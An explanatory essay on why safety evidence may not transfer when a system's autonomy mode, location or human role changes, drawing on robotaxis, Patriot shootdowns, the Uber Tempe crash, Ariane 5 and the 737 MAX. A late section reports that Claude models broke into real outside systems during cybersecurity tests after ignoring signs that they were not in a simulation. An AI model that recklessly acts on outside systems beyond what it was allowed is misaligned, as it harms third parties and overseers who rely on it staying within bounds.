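Predictions also depend on knowing the mileage. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examined how an insurer should set a price before a fleet arrives in a city, and found that a single rate pooled from three cities predicts a fourth badly. Jang's figures, which include minor crashes, give Phoenix 2.9 crashes per million miles and the other three cities a combined rate of 7.4. But Jang had to estimate the mileage, and assigned 40 per cent of it to Phoenix because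 that was the city's share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. Waymo's later totals imply that Phoenix's share had dropped to about a quarter in the first half of 2026. With that split, the rates would be about 4.5 in Phoenix and 6 elsewhere. The real gap is probably between these two estimates. Phoenix may well be an easier place to drive, since Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports another study that ranks its crash rate lowest.

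### From streets to freeways

Moving to freeways is a bigger change than moving to a new city. Before Waymo had any commercial freeway service, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated human crash rates on freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, so that Waymo's rates could later be compared with them. Human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. Waymo now drives on freeways, but it has too few miles there for a comparison, so its published results cover only other streets.

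Those street results may not carry over to freeways, because Waymo's advantage depends on the type of crash. It has had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer in rear-end collisions. Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided (389 of 841), and freeways have no intersections. Waymo could still do very well there.

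A good record in minor crashes may also be weak evidence about fatal ones. Scanlon and colleagues found that fatal crashes are more likely than minor ones to involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or an oncoming vehicle. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough to compare fatal crashes statistically.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's case is harder because the operating mode has changed. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software is a Level 2 feature, which a driver must supervise, but Tesla also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (June 2026) reported that US senators had asked for evidence behind the company's main safety claim. Even if the claim is right, it describes cars with a driver who can step in.

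The supervised record has value for driverless service. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles than its taxis and have met rare situations that a small fleet might not see for years. Their driving can show how common each condition is and where the software struggles. But a crash count leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented.

With a supervisor in the cab, the imaginary van's collision rates were 1, 10 and 100 per million hours on quiet roads, busy roads and crowded streets. If the supervisor prevents 90 per cent of collisions in all three conditions, the rates without a supervisor are 10, 100 and 1,000, and the van would have 28 collisions per million hours on the estate. If the supervisor instead prevents half the collisions on quiet roads, 90 per cent on busy roads and 99 per cent on crowded streets, the rates are 2, 100 and 10,000, and the van would have 111 collisions per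 million hours on the estate. The supervised record is the same in both cases, and reweighting can't distinguish them because the share of driving in each condition hasn't changed.

Tesla could narrow this gap by studying each moment when a driver took over and simulating what the car would have done next. The estimate would depend on how realistic the simulation was, and it would miss how a watching driver affects other people, such as a pedestrian who waits after making eye contact with the driver. Outsiders can't do this analysis from public crash reports, which lack the necessary data. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on, so the supervised miles may be easier than those a taxi has to drive.

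There is still little direct evidence from driverless service. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said its taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). With no incidents in that distance, the upper bound on the incident rate is 7.9 per million miles. If "notable" means an injury crash, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin would have a 29 per cent chance of driving that far without one. The result is good news for Tesla, but it can't show that the taxis are safer than human drivers.

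The later reports are less favourable and no more conclusive. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's service with the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi. That would be a poor record over 100,000 miles but might be a good one over several million, particularly as companies must report even minor contact. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage.

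Driverless service can also add kinds of failure that could not appear in the supervised record. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report from Tesla classed as a remote operator collision. A customer's car with a driver at the wheel has no remote operator, so no number of supervised miles could have shown how often remote operators crash.

Tesla's supervised crashes are rising too, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), in a newsletter critical of the company. It reports 414 off-highway crashes with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, up 186 per cent on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160 per cent. It also says that crashes rose faster than miles driven, and that off-highway driving grew from 36 to 42 per cent of the total. Under the reweighting formula, that shift would raise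 the overall crash rate by only 17 per cent (42/36 = 1.17) even if every crash happened off the highway. If Motorhead's comparison with mileage is right, any larger rise in the rate must have another cause, such as changes in the software, the drivers or how completely Tesla reports crashes.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful test would be for operators to publish a prediction before each new role begins. Waymo, for example, could state the range of injury rates it expects in its next city, based only on its record elsewhere. Outsiders could later check whether the actual rate fell inside that range. At present, people usually compare cities only after the results are in, when it is easy to find a reason why the new city was different.

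It would take many predictions about new deployments to learn which old evidence counts most. Jang tested whether a new city's crash rate is easier to predict from cities with similar streets than from all cities treated equally. Four cities were too few to tell, and Jang's simulations suggest that about twelve would be needed, even if the similarity matters. For now the predictions are very wide, and Jang's 95 per cent range for a first deployment in Boston runs from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles.

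A change of mode needs a different test, one that keeps the conditions the same. Tesla could run the same software on the same streets at the same hours, with a supervising driver in some cars and nobody in others. Before starting, it would use the drivers' takeovers to predict the crash rate of the empty cars. A few accurate predictions would do much more than another billion supervised miles to show that supervised miles count as evidence about unsupervised driving. Hospitals can test a model at less risk by running it silently. The four health systems did this with Epic's older version while doctors saw only the new version's alerts.

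For any of these tests to have a good chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled, the operator needs enough use to expect about ten failures at the old rate. For Waymo's injury crashes, that means about 15 million miles, which Waymo has not yet driven in Atlanta. Waymo has a crash with serious injuries about once in 100 million miles, so the same test would need roughly a billion miles, and the software would change many times before the fleet had driven that far.

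## What changes when the human's part changes

An engineer can treat an autonomy setting as a parameter, like a speed limit. The inspection drone has the same software, sensors and motors whether or not a pilot is watching, so most of its test results still apply to the machine. The opposite view is that each setting creates a different system, because the pilot is part of the system. A pilot recovers the drone from some share of faults, *r*, and turning off supervision cuts *r* to zero. Smaller changes are harder to judge, because someone stays at the controls and *r* can fall without anyone measuring it. This happened over about twenty years with Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile.

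### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threatening targets but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator does nothing, Patriot will therefore fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has studied Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls asking one of the manufacturer's engineers where the logic of the automatic mode came from. Hawley learned that the company had adapted it from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Once someone gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the battle, which was reasonable when the alternative was a nuclear strike.

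Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and targets are harder to identify. Early studies of Patriot, in which Hawley took part, supported the view that its automatic logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

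That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and a timing fault let a Scud through at Dhahran, but the Army came home confident and automatic mode became normal. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of relying on automation. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

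The operators' job changed too, from controlling the weapon to supervising a computer. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says this happened "by degrees", as successive upgrades added automation. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. The Army assumed that operators would catch these mistakes, but it never tested whether they could.

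### "Bring your launchers to ready"

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado.

Commanders then told batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to allow a second look before each shot, but Hawley describes how it failed.

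1. Radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor found no ballistic missile. Its own seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 that was in the wrong place, and the pilot died.

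In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the launchers. By adding standby to automatic mode, commanders had improvised a new operating mode during a war, and leaving standby handed control from people to the computer. The tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what they were trained to do.

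In other accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown, the operator played a more active part. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which found that an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without independently checking it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also say in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

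If they are right, the choice of mode mattered less than the crews' habit of trusting the computer. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, which is consistent with either account. A safety argument that relies on human approval therefore needs evidence that operators withhold approval when the computer is wrong.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

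The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days of war. The board called Patriot's operating approach, displays and software "a poor match to the conditions". The Army had trained crews to trust the software, which made sense for the heavy missile attacks it expected, but those attacks never came.

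Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. At that rate, a short campaign with 200 friendly flights would have about a one per cent chance of a shootdown, so automatic mode would probably look safe. About 60 batteries were in the field, and the board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so perhaps only one Patriot sighting in a million led to a fatal mistake. A trial with 10,000 sightings would almost certainly have missed the problem.

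Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight successes and a probable ninth, and called this a "substantial success". None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Requiring an operator to approve every shot might have protected the two aircraft but let a missile through.

The mode was also only one of several causes. The system that identifies aircraft as friend or foe performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, and the battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. Better identification might have saved the aircraft even with automatic mode on, so we can't tell from the shootdowns how much of the risk came from the mode.

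The board recommended more operator control, and the Army has since tied the mode to the target. According to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they normally use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. This rule is sensible because it approves mode and mission together. However, it still relies on Patriot to distinguish ballistic missiles from aircraft, which Patriot failed to do with the F/A-18. In a later test of new software, Hawley's team still saw crews engage friendly aircraft far too often.

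Giving humans more control can also fail. The US Navy's Aegis air defence system has modes much like Patriot's, but according to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy trains its crews to make more of the decisions themselves. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as a descending military aircraft.

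### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

With Patriot, the change of mode affected what the operators had to do. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, it also removed a piece of equipment. An Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. One operator was behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's findings.

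Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on when someone drove the car by hand, but switching to autonomous mode turned both off. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

Uber's software didn't fully replace the features it switched off. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If it was then too late to avoid the collision, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

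| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began the one-second wait |
| 0.2 | The wait ended and the alert sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour |

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting.

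Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. With no help from the driver, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These were variations on a single crash, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so emergency braking wouldn't necessarily prevent 85 per cent of crashes. A British research centre also recreated the crash on a test track, using the same model of Volvo and a dummy with a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or slowed a lot.

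In this case, the mode that relied more on the computer had fewer safeguards. Miles driven manually in the same car, with Volvo's automatic braking switched on, would have been poor evidence about its autonomous mode.

About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made that simple enough for the driver to do. The change removed someone who might have seen the pedestrian or told the driver to put the phone away, and it gave the driver a reason to look away from the road. Supervisors rarely checked recordings from the cars' driver-facing cameras. A safety argument based only on the claim that "a trained operator supervises the car" would have read the same before and after the cut.

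### Why better automation can make supervision worse

The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. An Army general described the same problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

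An improvement to the software can therefore make the whole system more dangerous. Suppose an update halves the drone's fault rate, from one per 1,000 hours to one per 2,000. Because pilots now see faults less often, they recover the drone from only 70 per cent of them, down from 90. Unrecovered faults then rise from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 hours. The update makes supervised flight safer only if pilots still recover the drone from more than 80 per cent of faults. Engineers who reuse the old figure for *r* would count the update as an improvement even if it made supervised flight more dangerous.

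After the fatal crash, Uber resolved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, so that emergency braking could stay on in autonomous mode. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Experiments on degrees of automation

Accidents show how a change of mode can go wrong. Experiments can measure more directly how often it does, because researchers can give people the same task with different amounts of automation. A 2014 meta-analysis, co-written by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, combined 18 such experiments and ranked the systems in each by degree of automation. It divided tasks into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranks higher if it does more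 of the work at any stage or takes over later stages.

The results are rank correlations. A value of +1 means a measure always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
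| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the person | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help people until the automation failed. After a failure, people did worst if the automation had been choosing actions for them and not just analysing information. For those comparisons the correlation was −0.90, though that figure apparently comes from only two experiments. The drone would make the same change if it went from warning its pilot about obstacles to deciding how to avoid them.

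These results are a good reason to test a new mode, but they can't replace the test. The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so the drone's owner can't use them to predict whether *r* will fall from 0.9 to 0.85 or to 0.3. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. None of the experiments let participants practise with failing automation beforehand, which is one of the obvious remedies.

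Researchers also disagree about whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends it as a guide for designers. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. In 2020 they reported that an experiment with professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator did not show the trade-off. Studies of cars have also disagreed about how partial automation affects drivers' workload and how often they look away from the road, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

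### Chatbots alone and with people

The people in those experiments supervised a machine. With a chatbot, a person usually supplies the information and decides what to do with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems drawn from ten scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any other source.

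| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues go further in their summary, saying people are better off with an online search or their own judgement.

The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. Nature Asia (2026) reports that users often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Such losses compound quickly. Suppose users describe the problem well enough in 60 per cent of cases, the model names the condition in 95 per cent of those, and users pick it out from the other suggestions in 60 per cent of those. The overall success rate would be 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 34 per cent. A model that always named the condition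 when users described the problem well enough would raise it only to 36 per cent.

The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated users predicted how badly real people would do, and that finding is likely to last longer. A developer who wants to move a model from answering doctors' questions to advising patients would have to test it with patients.

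### When the change helps

A different kind of user can get a very different result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students probably know better than most patients which symptoms matter and which suggestions are plausible. The comparison shows how much the model helped the students, but not whether they did better than the model would have done alone.

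Leaving one decision to a person can also help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they made the final decision to fire than when the computer did everything. Making that decision may have kept them more alert. But the experiment measured response times, and a fast response can still be wrong, as the Patriot crews' was.

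In other cases, giving people less to do helps, as with the F-16's automatic pull-up and the AI-supported readings in the MASAI screening trial. The evidence for both covered the people as well as the machine.

### What to test in each mode and at each handover

Changing the autonomy setting affects only some of the claims in an assurance case. The drone's battery capacity, for example, doesn't depend on the mode. But a claim needs new evidence, as it would for a different system, if it depends on what a person does, on a safeguard that the change turns off, or on what happens when nobody acts.

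| What could change | Test for the drone |
|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts | Simulate a fault in each mode, leave the controls alone and record what the drone does |
| Which safeguards are on | Create the same hazard in every mode, and check that obstacle braking and the parachute still work |
| Whether the pilot notices a fault | Introduce faults without warning after hours of uneventful flight |
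| Whether the pilot has time to take over | Measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the drone is safe again |
| Whether a command still means the same thing | Ask pilots, under time pressure, what each command will do in the current mode |
| Whether the pilot can still fly by hand | Test pilots who have only supervised for several months |

The timing results may rule out some handovers. If the drone loses power over the street, the pilot has only about two seconds to respond. A pilot who needs one second to look up and another to understand what is wrong has no time left to act, and training will not make that handover safe.

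The test for noticing faults is the hardest to run, because a pilot who has just dealt with one surprise will be watching for the next, so each pilot can provide only one or two realistic results. To show with 95 per cent confidence that pilots recover the drone from at least 90 per cent of faults, the owner needs 29 successes and no failures (0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.05), which could mean 29 pilots. Showing a recovery rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 successes and no failures.

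Six of the drone's 12 transitions give the pilot more to do. On each mission, these are the switches from supervised to manual flight, from unwatched to manual, and from unwatched to supervised. Testing all six, with 29 new pilots for each, would take 174 people. The other six transitions also need tests, because a pilot may not realise that the drone has taken over a task, or may give an order that now has a different effect, as the tactical director did.

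Few owners of inspection drones could find 174 pilots. Simulators would make the trials cheaper, and the owner could insert occasional fake faults into everyday work. Airports similarly add images of weapons to real X-ray scans of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how often they miss a weapon. A cheaper option is to rely less on the pilot. The owner could forbid handovers near buildings and fit a parachute that opens by itself. For the safety argument, the owner would then need evidence that the parachute works at the height the drone flies, and could get it by dropping the same drone many times.

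## Whether a change of role is noticed in time

The drone's owner can test a new handover, or ask an authority to approve it, only after realising that the drone has a new role. Every other approach described so far also depends on someone recognising the change. A regulator reviews the changes that people report, and a runtime monitor checks the conditions that engineers chose in advance. In the five cases below, people either missed a change of role or noticed it and misjudged what it affected. Conventional software failed in the first three, so investigators could trace each fault exactly.

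### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by auditors for the US Congress, attributes this failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

Patriot's designers expected it to move around Europe, run for only a few hours in each place, and shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed in one place, and the Scuds flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

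1. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. After 100 hours the count was 3,600,000.
2. The software converted this count to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 bits. Each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds short.
3. After 100 hours the error was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds.
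4. Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the software used its speed and the time to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate.
5. With the time wrong, the range gate was in the wrong place. The radar lost the Scud, and the battery never engaged it.

The prediction depends on the interval between two time readings, so an error shared by both would have cancelled out. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software, so it was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

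| Hours running | Clock error, seconds | Shift of the range gate, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures. The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than 3,750 miles per hour. At 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much.

The shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time, so the effects of the two changes of role multiplied. For an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour, four hours after start-up, the shift would be about 9 metres. The Scud was 2.5 times as fast and the battery had run 25 times as long, so the shift was 62.5 times as large.

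The Army office in charge of Patriot's software had a chance to prevent this. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 per cent, the point at which Patriot loses a Scud, after 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit. They assumed other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

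They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours, with each restart taking 60 to 90 seconds.

### The number that was too big for Ariane 5

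At Dhahran, the people responsible for the software did not know how crews were using it. Ariane 5 kept its guidance units almost unchanged from Ariane 4, even though everyone involved knew that it was a new rocket. It broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a value called horizontal bias, which the guidance software calculated and which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can only be between −32,768 and 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that range.

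Suppose, using invented figures, that the value on Ariane 4 rose steadily by 200 a second, reaching 8,000 after 40 seconds of flight, less than a quarter of the 32,767 limit. On Ariane 5 it would rise by 1,000 a second and pass the limit after about 33 seconds. The real failure came about 30 seconds after lift-off.

The conversion then failed, and the guidance computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup could not take over because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer processed diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke up under aerodynamic forces.

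The calculation aligned the guidance unit before launch and served no purpose in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late pause in the countdown would not force a realignment of 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

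The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an overflow. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, because they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias, one of those three, this was true only on Ariane 4. The source code did not record the reasoning, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to question it.

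Two kinds of test could have exposed the mistake. The supplier could have fed Ariane 5's planned flight path into a real guidance unit on the ground, but the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's requirements. Other engineers did simulate complete flights, but they used software models in place of the real guidance units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board reports that a simulation run after the accident, with the real software and flight path, reproduced the failure.

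### How MCAS got more control

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. It acted only when both the g-force and the angle of the wing to the airflow were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure,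 is the source of both figures.

The new version of MCAS no longer needed a high g-force to activate, so a false reading from one angle sensor was enough to trigger it. This happened shortly after take-off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. An earlier MCAS, on a US Air Force tanker, had used at least two sensors and moved the tail only once each time it activated.

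Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examines this assumption. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, a movement Boeing expected pilots to handle.

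The higher limit made a slow response much more dangerous. If a pilot took ten seconds to respond, the original version would have stopped at 0.6 degrees, but the new one would have moved the full 2.5 degrees, which takes 9.3 seconds. The reviewers found no studies supporting the response times in the FAA's guidance. The usual three-second allowance for reacting dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

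Boeing did reassess MCAS after the change. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots tried the failure again in a simulator, and Boeing kept its rating at "major", two levels below "catastrophic". But the tests moved the tail without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the flights that crashed, the false sensor reading that moved the tail also shook the captain's control column and produced conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, so the pilots had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

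The FAA could have questioned this test, but Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the low-speed role. Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff saw the new version on test flights. Courthouse News reports that the US transport department's inspector general found that flight-test staff knew about the change, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not.

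Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, there might be "greater certification and training impact" if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function. The attendees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

FAA rules made the change easier to miss. The guidance on when a changed aircraft needs a completely new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or the crew's role as "substantial". For smaller changes, reviewers looked at the changed part and whatever it affected. MCAS depended on the angle sensor, but the sensor fell outside that review because Boeing had not changed it and MCAS did not affect it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine parts that can affect the changed one.

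### Drivers who change the role themselves

Boeing's managers had to approve the new version of MCAS at a meeting, but a Tesla owner can change the car's role by turning onto a different road or looking at a phone. Tesla intended Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, to be used on controlled-access highways by drivers who constantly watch the road.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and singled out 467. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* lists three groups, including 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard, and 145 in which the car left the road when grip was poor.

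In the remaining 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had switched Autosteer off by accident. These are probably the clearest examples of an unnoticed change of mode, because a driver who thinks the car is steering has no reason to steer.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that people could use so freely, and that this mismatch left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. No authority had reviewed Autopilot's role before it went on sale, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles.

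In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to update their software. NHTSA notes that Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Teslarati, the update added checks on drivers who use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and it suspends the feature for those who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Drivers can still use Autosteer on other roads. Quartz reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the update worked, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

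A newer investigation covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which is supposed to warn drivers when its cameras have poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software failed to detect the poor visibility and warn the driver properly. The agency has since moved to an engineering analysis, usually the last step before a recall. Electrek reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and involves nine crashes, one of them fatal.

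### Models that took a real network for a simulation

General-purpose AI can also act on a false description of its own situation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected the test environment to the internet.

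The tests wrongly assumed that the models could reach only simulated systems. The obvious way to catch this mistake was to check the connection before each test instead of relying on the intended set-up. But the models also had evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) because they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

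The instruction "this is a simulation" worked much like a context box at the top of a safety argument. The models' actions might have been acceptable if the statement had been true, but nothing in the task required them to check.

### What carries over from older software

Some of the causes in the first three cases have little to do with the type of software. Engineers kept an old component because it had worked, relied on assumptions that reviewers did not see, and tested parts separately. A company that moves an AI model to a new task can make all these mistakes. The MCAS finding about pilots' response times applies most directly to AI, because it concerns people.

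The faults themselves are less comparable to those of a neural network. Patriot lost Scuds after about 20 hours of continuous operation, and Ariane's software failed on values above 32,767. An engineer who knew these limits could have written them in a manual, but a neural network usually has no such number. It may get gradually worse as images become less like its training data, or fail on one image and succeed on another that looks almost the same.

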